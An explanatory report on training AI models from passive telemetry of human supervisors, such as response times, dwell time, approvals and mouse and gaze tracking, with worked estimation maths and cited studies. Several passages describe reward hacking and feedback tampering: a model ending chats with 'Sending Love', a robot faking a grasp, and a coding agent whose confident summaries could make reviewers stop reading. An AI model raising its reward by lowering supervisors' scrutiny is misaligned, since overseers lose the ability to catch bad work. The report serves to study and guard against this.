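# Risks of training AI on passive telemetry of its human supervisors

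## What passive telemetry is and the decision it poses

Passive telemetry is a record of a person's behaviour that software captures as a by-product of their work, without asking them for a judgement. When the work is checking an AI system's output, the record includes details such as how long the person read, where they slowed down and what they changed before approving it. Developers can train AI models on these records, which cost little to collect and accumulate quickly. The risk is that training can improve the recorded measurements either by making the model's work better or by changing how the people who check it behave, and the measurements alone may not show which happened.

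Take a software engineer who asks a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own) to fix a bug. The agent proposes a patch. The engineer reads it, pauses, scrolls back to the top, deletes two lines and accepts the rest. Nobody asked the engineer for an opinion, yet software can keep a fairly full account of that minute. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation for the AI company's coding agent Claude Code, covers several of the pieces, and other developers and researchers log the rest:

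- As the engineer types the request, Claude Code can log its length, and its text if an administrator switches that on.
- During the pause, Claude Code counts the milliseconds it spends waiting for a permission decision. It also keeps a running total of the time the user was active, typing or reading.
- While the engineer scrolls, software can follow the mouse and even the eyes. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, logged both about ten times a second, using ordinary webcams, as paid online workers read chatbot answers.
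- The two deleted lines leave a difference between what the agent wrote and what the engineer kept. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, may collect accepted and modified outputs from individual users of its Copilot assistant, along with the code around the cursor and the way users navigate their files.
- At the approval, Claude Code logs the decision and where it came from: a person who agreed once, a person who chose not to be asked again, or a rule that let the action through without showing anybody a prompt.
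- Later on, a developer can check whether the edit survives in the codebase, a measure that Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report for the code editor Cursor.

Anthropic describes the Claude Code records as data that customers export to their own monitoring systems, not as training data, though whoever holds such records could decide to use them differently.

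Some of these measurements have standard names. Dwell time is how long a person keeps an output in view or reads it. Hesitation is the delay before a person decides; researchers call it response time when they measure it from the moment the choice appears. The acceptance rate is the share of an AI system's suggestions or requests that the supervisor approves. Organisations usually care about scrutiny, meaning how thoroughly a supervisor checks an output before deciding, but no log records it. For example, a supervisor who kept an output open for forty seconds may have read it carefully or taken a phone call.

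A supervisor is anyone whose job or role includes checking, approving or correcting an AI system's output. This includes paid annotators who compare chatbot answers, a colleague who reviews the agent's patch before it reaches customers, and the engineer, who probably thinks of the job as using a tool. The wide definition matters because the engineer may be the only person who checks the agent's work.

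Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a rating, a comparison or a written correction. The research literature is less consistent about what counts as explicit. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes heart reactions as implicit, although users give them by holding a finger on a chatbot's message and picking a heart. Such a reaction is a deliberate judgement, however light, so it belongs with explicit feedback. The content of a message such as "no, use the other library" is also explicit feedback, but the fact that the engineer had to send a second message, and how soon they sent it, is telemetry. An approval click is harder to classify. The engineer clicks to get on with the job, not to grade the model, so it makes most sense to treat the click as telemetry when a developer later reuses it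 for training.

### Why developers want it

Users rarely rate AI responses. Chang and colleagues put the share of users who give feedback such as a thumbs-up at 1 to 3%, citing Wang, Li and colleagues (2025). *DRIFT*, the paper they cite, states the figure without having measured it, so it is best read as a rough order of magnitude. Han and colleagues give a firmer figure for Meta's chatbot, where about 0.1% of the model's messages received a heart. This is a share of messages rather than users, so it does not conflict with the first figure. These few ratings are also unrepresentative. Wang and colleagues note that people who rate often hold extreme opinions. At Meta, the hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI and personal writing, and users often gave them as a warm way to say goodbye.

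Developers can pay annotators instead, but that is expensive, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow written guidelines may not want what everyday users want. Developers can also ask users for feedback more often, but that interrupts them. When the engineer reviewed the patch, telemetry recorded a pause, an edit and an approval without interrupting the work.

GitHub offers some evidence that this helps. After it began training on interaction data from Microsoft employees, it saw improvements, including higher acceptance rates in several languages. It then extended the practice to individual Copilot users who do not opt out, starting on 24 April (GitHub, *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). Acceptance rates would rise if suggestions got better, but also if developers became less careful. Nothing suggests that the second happened at GitHub, but the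 acceptance rate alone could not rule it out.

More data is not always more useful, either. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on the feedback users leave in ordinary chats. Using the content of that feedback helped on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones.

### From a log to a changed model

The engineer's behaviour affects the model only if a developer turns it into a training signal. First, the software on the engineer's machine sends the developer a log of each event, with identifiers for matching a pause or a deletion to the output that prompted it.

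Next, someone has to decide how to score the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model by trial and error, the reward is the number the model is trained to increase. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives a very simple rule for a tool that suggests code as a person types. A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab. It counts as not accepted if the user edits something else or does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user was only looking away from the screen.

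That example is a case of a general problem, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write as an equation:

Y = Y* × T

Y records whether the user acted, for example by copying an answer. Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer and 0 if not, and T is 1 if the user was disposed to act on that opinion. A copy shows that Y* and T are both 1. Without a copy, both remain unknown, because the user may have disliked the answer, or liked it and felt no need to copy it. The disposition to act also varies with the material, because people copy factual answers into documents but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. A developer who counts every uncopied answer as a failure will therefore train the model on many false dislikes. The paper proposes estimating Y* and T separately. This worked in tests, but they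 used user behaviour simulated from existing ratings, not live logs.

The equation also implies that a model trained with Y as its reward is rewarded both for giving better answers and for anything about its answers that makes people more willing to copy them.

The next, optional step is to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts human judgements or behaviour and whose predictions then serve as the reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration, shows why this is useful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. The person gave about 900 judgements in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. The reward model scored the attempts that no person had watched. Those judgements were explicit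 comparisons, whereas Han and colleagues built a similar reward model from a million logged responses, each marked by whether the user had sent a heart.

Some designs connect the supervisor to the update more directly. RLinf's design has no reward model and uses the Tab press itself as the reward. Chang and colleagues trained a reward model that needs mouse and gaze data as input, so a developer has to show people new answers in every round of training.

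Then comes the update. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual loop: the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Training looks for the weights ω that make the average reward as large as possible:

maximise over ω: E[r(X)]

Here X is a prompt and the response the model wrote using the weights ω, r is the reward, and E is an average. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. If an accepted patch gets a reward of 1 and a rejected patch gets 0, training makes patches like the accepted one more likely, without taking into account why the engineer accepted it.

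Finally, the developer tests the new version and releases it, and its outputs produce the next logs. On-policy training means training on data produced by the current version of the model, so each update affects the next batch of data. Cursor can complete this cycle in about five hours. To find out whether a release helped, developers commonly run an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to different versions of a system (usually two) and compares their behaviour. Han and colleagues used this method to compare three versions of Meta's chatbot. The version that weighted predicted hearts most heavily received 28% more hearts than the version that gave them no weight.

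They also found that too much weight on hearts could lead the model to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way its designers did not intend. Feedback tampering is reward hacking that works by influencing the people whose feedback produces the reward. In a small example from the 2017 research, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed that by adding visual cues for depth. A coding agent could in principle have a more lasting effect. If its confident summaries led engineers to stop reading the code, they would accept more of its patches, both good and bad, and would keep the habit when reviewing later ones.

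### Four uses of the same log

How much a developer should worry about this depends on what the telemetry is for, and the phrase "training on user data" covers several purposes without distinguishing them.

The developer may want examples for the model to imitate, and would then train it to write code like the patch without its two deleted lines. *DRIFT* describes a precursor from 2019, a chatbot that monitored its users' satisfaction and added the exchanges they were satisfied with to its own training data. Although the model learns from the engineer's correction, the safety of imitation depends a lot on how the developer picks the examples. Han and colleagues trained their model by sampling four responses at a time and using the one that scored best. A developer who trains a model to imitate only the patches that engineers accepted fastest is doing much the same thing, with speed of acceptance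 as the score.

Telemetry can also weight explicit labels. An annotator states which of two answers is better, and the response time suggests by how much, on the theory that people decide faster when the difference is large. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) trains reward models on this combination. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the ratio z/t, where z is the choice and t the time taken. If z is +1 for the first answer and −1 for the second, then choosing the first answer after two seconds counts as 0.5, and after ten seconds as 0.1. Response time changes only the size of the preference and not its direction, which limits the damage a misleading time can do, although an answer that rushes people into choosing it would get more credit than it deserves.

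Using telemetry as the reward goes further, because behaviour then determines the direction as well. RLinf's Tab rule does this, and so did Chang and colleagues, who inferred from mouse movements which of two answers a person preferred and trained the model towards that one. The Tab rule needs no stated judgements. Chang and colleagues asked people which answer they preferred in order to train their reward model, but a developer can then apply such a model to new answers without asking anyone. In both cases, anything that shifts the behaviour can shift the reward.

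The remaining use, measuring how well oversight works, can be done without changing the model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of the agent's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that many people approve the prompts by reflex. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which each of 1,053 paid testers was at some point shown a clearly dangerous command in place of a routine one. They caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, so people may well be more careful at work, but that would not obviously explain why the testers got worse as they went on.

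If approval is the reward, an approval rate of 97% is close to a perfect score, but it is also a warning that supervisors may not be checking the work. A team can't easily use the rate both as a reward and as a measure of oversight, because once training pushes it up, it no longer reliably shows whether anyone is still checking. Even before training, the rate can overstate how much people review. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic usage data showing that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. An analyst who ignores where each approval came from will count those sessions as agreement by a person who may never have looked.

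Anyone who builds, buys or audits such a system has to decide which of these uses to allow for each signal. In the engineer's case, the developer might train the model to imitate the corrected patch, use the pause to adjust the weight of a rating the engineer chose to give, and show the pause to whoever is responsible for checking that people still read the code, but keep the approval out of the reward. Another team might reasonably choose differently, but it does have to choose, because one log can feed all four uses and companies do not always specify which they intend. GitHub, for example, lists accepted outputs, navigation patterns and thumbs-up ratings together as data to train and improve its models. The choice should depend on how much each signal reveals about the quality of the work, and on how easily a model could change that signal by affecting the engineer instead of improving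 the patch.

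## Reading hesitation: what a supervisor's response time reveals

The engineer paused before accepting most of the patch. A long pause might mean that the patch was only slightly better than nothing, which the approval alone doesn't show. Most attempts to use response times in training rely on the drift-diffusion model, a theory of what happens during a pause. Psychologists use it to explain both what people choose and how long they take.

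### From a pause to a number

Suppose the engineer must approve or reject a patch. In the model, the engineer starts undecided, with a running total of evidence at zero. As the engineer reads, the total rises when something favours approval and falls when something favours rejection. Its average rate of change is r, which is how much better approving seems than rejecting, and random noise is added to it. The engineer approves if the total reaches +a and rejects if it reaches −a. The threshold a represents caution, since a cautious person waits for more evidence. The model also applies to an annotator choosing between two answers, where r is the difference in quality between the first and the second.

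Two formulas follow from this. One gives the chance of choosing the first option, which here is approval:

P(choose first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

The other gives the average time the decision takes:

mean time = a · tanh(ar) / r

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. When the options seem equally good, r is zero and the mean time is a², its maximum for that level of caution. Developers already know the first formula as the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning comparisons into rewards, so the theory adds to standard practice.

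Now let Y be +1 if the person chooses the first option and −1 otherwise, and let T be the time taken. (These are not the Y and T of the earlier equation about copied answers.) The average of Y is tanh(ar). Dividing that by the average time cancels the tanh and leaves r/a. For a person with a = 1 this becomes

r = E[Y] / E[T]

Someone who chooses consistently and quickly has a strong preference, but it is for the work as they see it. A patch with a well-hidden bug can still have a high r, and no amount of timing data would correct that.

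The link between speed and strength does not depend entirely on this model. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) showed that response times can reveal which option people prefer without any assumption about how the noise in their choices is distributed. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) gave a method that also works for generalisations of the drift-diffusion model and for some alternatives to it.

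### Where the extra information comes from

For a supervisor with a = 1, if training improves a model's patches from r = 2 to r = 3, the chance of approval rises only from 0.982 to 0.998, but the mean time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33. The times therefore show the improvement much more clearly than the approvals do.

A supervisor's response times are informative only on average. Sawarni and colleagues' formula for the spread of response times gives a standard deviation of about 0.32 at r = 2. That is two-thirds of the mean, so a single pause provides very little information. The average over a hundred decisions is accurate to within about 0.03, which is enough to distinguish a mean of 0.48 from one of 0.33. A developer who counted rejections over the same hundred decisions would find roughly two in the first case and roughly none in the second.

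Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, worked out when response times add useful information to choices. If someone always picks the same option, their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it, so the information in a choice shrinks towards zero as the preference gets stronger. The information in a choice and its response time together shrinks much more slowly. For weak preferences, they found that response times added little but did no harm. Their example is an online shop whose users skip nearly every product, where a quick skip and a slow skip mean different things. A coding agent whose users approve 97% of its permission prompts is in much the same position.

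Their tests used three datasets of real choices and response times, including one in which 42 people chose between gambles with food prizes. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and used the fitted models to simulate people answering questions. A learning algorithm had a fixed amount of each simulated person's time to find that person's favourite option. It made fewer mistakes on all three datasets when it used response times as well as choices. Because the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model by construction, this is good evidence that the method works if the model is right, but much weaker evidence that the model is right.

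Sawarni and colleagues studied a setting closer to how developers train reward models, in which data arrives passively and a neural network computes the rewards. For simple linear rewards, they proved that error grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards when learning from choices alone, but only polynomially when response times are included. Their method needs an estimate of the average response time for each comparison, which is hard to get, so they designed a training objective that small errors in the estimate have little effect on. It beat choice-only training in a test on about 500,000 generated images, but an existing scoring model supplied the preferences and the researchers simulated the response times.

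Response times did improve predictions in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, which used the same food gambles to predict the choices of people who were not in the model's training data. Given 16 example choices from the new people, accuracy was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. In the paper's simulations, however, response times helped only with unfamiliar kinds of people. For familiar kinds, adding them lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 87.8% with the simpler of the two models tested. The paper also warns that response time may be hard to measure reliably in practice.

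### Averaging over people who disagree

Preferences are harder to infer from many supervisors than from one. Preference datasets usually pool choices from many anonymous people who want different things, and counting those choices can favour the wrong answer. Suppose everyone has a = 1, 60% of raters mildly prefer answer A (r = 1), and 40% strongly prefer answer B (r = −3). The average preference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which favours B. But A wins about 53% of the comparisons, because each choice counts the same however strongly the person feels.

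The response times contain the missing information, since B's supporters decide in less than half the time A's supporters take (0.33 versus 0.76). But the simple ratio, E[Y]/E[T], doesn't extract it. Pooled across everyone, the ratio is about +0.10, which still favours A.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by multiplying each choice by a weight that depends on its own response time, and only then averaging:

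estimated average preference = average of Y · w(T)

They prove that exactly one smooth function w gives the correct result for every mix of preferences, even if each rater makes only one choice. They also show how to estimate a from the pooled response times if all raters share the same a. The function gives fast choices very large weights. With a = 1, a choice made at time 0.1 gets a weight of about 9, and one made at time 0.5 gets about 1.

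One test with recorded response times used 13,793 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The goal was to estimate the participants' average preference from a sample of choices with the names removed. Each estimate was scored by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two preferences point in the same direction. Estimates from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, an error of about 6.5 degrees. Adding response times raised the score to 0.998, an error of about 3.6 degrees. The improvement looks real, but choices alone already gave good estimates, and each person's preference consisted of just two numbers, which makes the task much less messy than comparing two long chatbot answers.

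Averaging in this way lets an intense minority outvote a mild majority. The paper defends this as a utilitarian goal, and it may often be the right one. In practice, the averaging also gives more influence to anyone who answers fast, for whatever reason.

### When haste looks like strong approval

All these methods require a to be known, or at least constant. For example, suppose a careless supervisor with a = 0.5 reviews work with a true r of 1. The average of Y is tanh(0.5) = 0.46, and the mean time is 0.5 × 0.46 / 1 = 0.23. An estimator that assumes a = 1 divides the average of Y by the mean time and returns r = 2. The supervisor's haste looks like strong approval, so the work appears twice as good as it is.

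An estimator that uses only choices errs in the opposite direction from one that also uses response times. When both assume that a = 1, the first recovers a × r and the second recovers r/a. The table applies both to the same piece of work, where the true r is 1.

| Supervisor | Chance of approval | Mean time | Estimate from choices alone | Estimate from choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless (a = 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 2 |
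| Average (a = 1) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful (a = 2) | 0.98 | 1.93 | 2 | 0.5 |

Careless supervisors choose more erratically, so the choice-only method makes good work look mediocre. Adding response times replaces this error with the opposite one. When supervisors tend to favour a piece of work, anything that makes them less cautious raises the estimate, whether it is a deadline, boredom or something about the output itself. A model trained on the estimate could therefore gain by lowering scrutiny. When supervisors tend to reject the work, the same haste makes it look worse than it is.

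This version of the model also omits reflexive approval, which is probably a common kind of carelessness. The model starts the evidence at zero, halfway between the thresholds, but a supervisor who approves by reflex starts close to the approval threshold. Suppose a = 1, the patch is exactly as good as no patch, and the evidence starts at 0.5. The supervisor then approves 75% of the time and takes 0.75 units of time on average to decide, so the ratio gives r = 0.67 for a patch with no value. An estimate from choices alone would also be wrong, at about 0.55, and using response times makes the error a little larger.

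Li and colleagues estimated caution, a, at between 0.715 and 2.467 among the 42 people who chose between food gambles. If those people had all felt equally strongly about something, the least cautious would have seemed to care roughly 3.5 times as much as the most cautious.

Sawarni and colleagues point out that a developer who doesn't know a can still learn r/a, which is enough for ordinary training because dividing every reward by the same number doesn't change their order. But if caution differs between people or patches, the rewards are divided by different numbers and their order can change. The simulations didn't test this case. They covered values of a from 0.5 to 2.5, and the method had a lower error than choice-only training at every value, but each run used a single a throughout.

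Echenique and colleagues report that when raters differ in caution, their estimate of *a* settles on the lowest value in the group, so the method treats everyone as if they were as careless as the most careless rater. More careful raters take longer, and their choices count for less because the weights fall steeply with time. They say the estimate remains approximately accurate if caution varies only within a narrow range. If caution varies with something the developer can observe, such as task type or interface, they suggest estimating *a* separately for each group.

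A developer can also multiply the two estimates, which removes a entirely. Choices give a × r and choices with times give r/a, so the product is r². For the careless supervisor that is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct. Li and colleagues tested an existing estimator that works this way and found it less consistent than the plain ratio. It depends on how often a person would make the same choice again, and for someone who approves everything the formula gives infinity unless the developer substitutes a slightly lower approval rate. Supervisors rarely review the same patch twice, so the developer would have to use choices on patches they are willing to treat as similar.

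Dividing the two estimates instead of multiplying them gives a², which measures caution. This may be the more useful number for a team that wants to know whether its reviewers are still checking, but it has the same practical problems.

### Why it failed on real text

In laboratory choices between snacks, people take in the options almost at once. Li and colleagues estimated that participants in the food gambles spent between 0.2 and 1.9 seconds on everything except deciding, and ignoring this delay barely changed their results. Text takes much longer to take in. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to say which of two long answers they preferred, and they must have spent most of that time reading.

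This delay obscures most of the information in the pause. In the earlier example, moving from r = 2 to r = 3 raised the ratio by half. If reading adds 10 units to every time, the same improvement raises the ratio by about 5%. If the better pair of answers also takes 12 units to read instead of 10, its ratio is lower than the worse pair's, so the estimator would mostly be measuring length. Subtracting the reading time helps only if the developer knows it. Sawarni and colleagues show that their method tolerates small errors in an assumed delay, and Echenique and colleagues can estimate a delay that is the same for everyone, but reading time depends on both the text and the reader.

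*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test on text. Its method assumes much less than the drift-diffusion model does. It uses only the order of response times, and it compares times only within groups where a faster answer plausibly means a stronger preference, such as the answers of a single annotator. It sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, then trains the reward model to predict a large difference in quality for the fastest and a small one for the slowest, always in favor of the response the annotator chose.

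In simulations, reward models trained with ResponseRank performed as well as ordinarily trained ones while using only 61 to 83% of the data, even though each simulated group responded at its own speed. A method that assumed a fixed formula linking response time to preference did worse than training that ignored response times, because it couldn't account for those differences in speed.

Then the researchers tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four judgements for each pair. Response time was not a useful signal there, but agreement between annotators was. When the method ranked comparisons by how many of the four people agreed, the reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on a separate benchmark than one trained the ordinary way, and it matched that model with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking annotators whether their preference was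 slight or clear produced a gain of 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Measuring agreement requires arranging for several people to judge the same pair, whereas response time is a by-product of each judgment. The advantage of agreement is that, under the drift-diffusion model, annotators who hurry choose more erratically and so agree less, which makes the preference look weaker rather than stronger. This advantage disappears if they all lean towards the same answer before reading, for example because it is longer or sounds more confident.

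Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's procedure may explain the failure. Its annotators also had to say how strong their preference was, rate the answers in several categories and give reasons, all of which lengthened the recorded times and could have hidden any link with preference. If so, a simpler task might still give useful times, but the text-span experiment gives some reason for doubt. Asking its annotators to mark and label passages as well as choose an answer raised the average time only from 419 to 455 seconds. The two procedures differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that careful reading can take up most of the time even when annotators only have to choose the better answer. Kaufmann and colleagues had also grouped the comparisons by length, but the times were still not a useful signal.

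Some evidence suggests that reading times for text carry information. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse tracking to follow annotators as they compared two answers, and found that longer reading times went with lower agreement between annotators, as the theory predicts for close calls. However, annotators re-read an answer in about half of all trials, and re-reading went with higher agreement. Slower reading and re-reading both add to the total time, so a developer who sees only that total cannot tell which occurred.

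Ranking response times within one annotator removes some of these problems. Suppose one annotator takes 5, 8 and 12 seconds over three comparisons, and another takes 20, 30 and 45 seconds over the same three. If a developer pooled the times, the first annotator would seem to feel strongly about everything and the second about nothing. Ranking each annotator's times separately shows that the two agree about which comparison was easiest. It also cancels out the effects of a consistently slow reader, a slow computer or a careless temperament. If annotators become less careful during the working day, the developer can also rank times within each session.

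Each of these corrections depends on the developer knowing what to group by. Two patches reviewed by the same engineer in the same hour belong to the same group. If one comes with a reassuring summary and the engineer stops reading early, the method will rank that approval as the stronger one.

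## Reading dwell time, gaze, mouse movement and typing

A supervisor's reading time hides the pause that response-time models need, but reading behaviour might be informative in itself. If the engineer keeps a patch open for four minutes, they may find it interesting, be unable to follow it, be checking every line, or have stepped away. A developer who treats long dwell as approval would reward confusing patches, and one who treats it as a bad sign would penalise patches that got a proper review.

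Website designers have the same disagreement. *Efficiently Engaging*, a study of user tests, contrasts the aim of keeping people longer on advertising-funded sites with the view that good design lets people finish quickly.

### What dwell time predicts

Early studies found that people spend longer on news stories that interest them. Kelly and Belkin (2004), in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, tested whether this holds for ordinary, mixed work. They gave seven doctoral students laptops that logged everything they did for fourteen weeks. Each week the students rated how useful they had found a selection of the web pages they had opened. Display time was related to usefulness for only one student, but it varied with the task for five. One student, for example, kept news pages open longer than shopping pages. Seven students are too few to show that this is true of everyone, but a developer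 who averaged their display times would have learned more about who was reading, and for what task, than about which pages were useful.

The study's logging software kept shutting down, so the researchers tried to fill the gaps with times from a server that relayed the page requests. For the 2,776 page views that had both measurements, the correlation between the two was practically zero (0.013), so the researchers had to discard the server times. The measured time a page was open depends heavily on which machine records it.

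Of the problems with dwell time, the reader's absence is the easiest to reduce. Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, logged people doing small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. On a task that took about 73 seconds of work, the marketplace's timer was off by 21 seconds on average, because workers often accept several tasks and leave them open. Software can subtract the time when a window is in the background. This removes some of the time the reader was away, but it doesn't help distinguish confusion from careful reading.

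### Clicks, trust and position

This problem arose with search engines two decades ago. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tested whether a click on a search result indicates approval of it. The researchers tracked students' eyes as they used Google to answer ten questions. Separate judges then ranked the results by how promising they looked.

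The students looked at the first two results almost equally often, but clicked the first far more. Google might have put the better result first, so the researchers secretly altered the page for some members of a second group, none of whom suspected it. Some saw the top two results swapped, and others saw the whole list reversed. In the swapped condition, when the judges thought the first result was better than the second, participants clicked the first alone 15 times and the second alone once. When the judges thought the second was better, participants still clicked the first alone 10 times and the second alone 7 times. Both relevance and position affected what people clicked. The researchers call the effect of position trust bias, because people relied on Google to have put the best result at the top.

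They also found that clicks depend on the alternatives. When they reversed the list, people clicked on results that the judges had ranked lower (3.27 on average, against 2.67 in the other conditions). A click therefore shows only that a result looked better than those around it, not that it was good.

This suggests that clicks are safer to read as relative preferences. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, a developer can infer that they preferred the third to the second. Eye tracking supports this inference, because people mostly scanned from the top down and so had probably seen the result they skipped. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while the judges matched one another 89.5% of the time. Agreement was about as high when the researchers swapped or reversed the results. Joachims and colleagues (2007) later found that these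 preferences also hold across a series of reworded searches.

The rule works partly because a click on the top result produces no preference, since there is nothing above it to skip. A user who trusts Google blindly and always clicks the top result therefore contributes no data. Another rule in the study assumed that people prefer a clicked result to the one just below it. Under that rule, someone who always clicked the top result without reading anything would appear to agree with the judges 62.4% of the time, because Google's order is usually right. Similarly, when a team checks telemetry against expert labels, a supervisor who approves everything will look like a fairly accurate judge if most of the agent's patches are good.

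A coding agent usually presents one patch, so the engineer has no alternative to skip. The agent's developer can sometimes show two patches in random order, or compare one person's clicks on similar tasks, as with response times. Without such a comparison, a reward based on clicks also rises with the engineer's trust in the agent, whether or not the agent has earned it.

### Predicting preferences from the mouse and the eyes

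Chang and colleagues applied these ideas to chatbot answers. Their dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 interactions from 59 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker chose a topic to learn about and asked a chatbot at least three questions. In 695 of the interactions, answers from two different models appeared side by side and the worker said which was better. The researchers turned the mouse and gaze logs into features, such as how far into each answer the worker got and how they divided their time between the two. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the worker's choice. Reward models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%.

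The researchers then tested whether better predictions produced better models. They used each set of predicted preferences to train eight small language models with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy at predicting choices | Gain in score after training |
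|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated choices | – | 0.11 |

The most accurate predictor did not produce the best models. Mouse data alone gave the gain of 0.35, and adding gaze cut it almost in half. Chang and colleagues suspect that the combined version learned noise in the webcam data. Training on predictions from mouse movements also worked better than training on the choices they were meant to predict. The researchers attribute this to the confidence level attached to each prediction, which let training concentrate on the clear cases, while the stated choices all counted equally. If so, a developer might get much of the benefit by asking people how sure they are of their choices.

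Even the best gain is modest on a ten-point scale. The trained models' answers beat those from their earlier versions 54% of the time and lost 42% of the time. The answers also became shorter, so padding doesn't explain the improvement. Human raters also preferred the trained model's answers on a small sample of 30 prompts, but they rated the mouse-and-gaze version, not the mouse-only version that did best.

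Much of the value of mouse data seems to come from scrolling. On long answers, readers had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll, so it followed their eyes closely. On short answers, the mouse was often somewhere else, and the random forest relied more on gaze. The gain from mouse-based training was 0.22 points for short answers and 0.43 for long ones. An interface that shows the whole answer at once, or one operated from the keyboard, might lose a lot of the signal.

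The 64% accuracy may be inflated and may not carry over to other settings. The researchers chose the 50 most useful features by looking at all the comparisons, including those they later used for testing. Without that step, accuracy was 61%, so the improvement over text may be closer to six points than nine. Twenty-seven people did 80% of the tasks, and the researchers seem to have split the data by comparison rather than by person, so accuracy on new people could be lower. The task was also unusual. The answers came from strong models and rarely contained obvious errors, and the workers didn't know the topics well, so their preferences were hard to predict from text and there was plenty of room for other signals to help. An engineer reviewing code they understand may behave quite differently.

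Absolute readings did badly here too. When workers saw one answer at a time and rated it from 1 to 5, a random forest using the same kinds of features explained only about 5% of the variation in their ratings. Workers rarely changed their score within a session. Predicting whether workers preferred the current answer to the previous one worked better, with 63% accuracy, but only after the researchers corrected for 70% of the replies favouring the current answer.

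Chang and colleagues found that people spend more time on the answer they like and are more likely to finish reading it. This is consistent with the drift-diffusion model, in which a long decision implies a weak preference, because the two concern different quantities. The total time before a choice may show how close the options are, and the way a person divides that time may show which one they favour.

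A model rewarded for how far people read could also raise its score by leaving the important point until the end. This experiment showed no sign of that, but each model had only one round of preference training, on a fixed set of answers, so none could learn by trial and error what keeps people reading.

### What typing and other activity predict

Rzeszotarski and Kittur asked whether activity logs could show how well someone had done a task. They recorded clicks, scrolling, mouse movement, keystrokes and delays in three kinds of paid work.

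In the first, workers picked out the nouns in a list of 40 words. A model used the number of clicks, the number of boxes touched and the gap between the two timers to predict whether each submission passed an 80% accuracy threshold, and was right 83% of the time. Guessing "pass" every time would have been right 63% of the time. But most of the boxes should have stayed empty, so counting clicks was almost the same as reading the answers. Using only scrolling, mouse movement and the timer gap, the model was still right 78% of the time.

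The second task was writing tags for images. The number of different characters typed and the total time identified cheating with 93% accuracy, but only 17 of the 114 submissions were clear cheats, so labelling every submission as not cheating would have been 85% accurate. Predictions of tag quality had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings. In the third task, people read a passage and answered questions about it. The correlation between predicted and actual scores fell to 0.26, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Reviewing a patch is probably more like the reading task than the other two, because most of the work happens in the reviewer's head.

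The reading task also shows how easily typing data can mislead. Longer delays between keystrokes were associated with fewer correct answers. The researchers attribute this to many successful workers copying and pasting their short answer from the passage, which produces no typing delay. Without that explanation, the correlation could be mistaken for evidence that hesitant people understood less.

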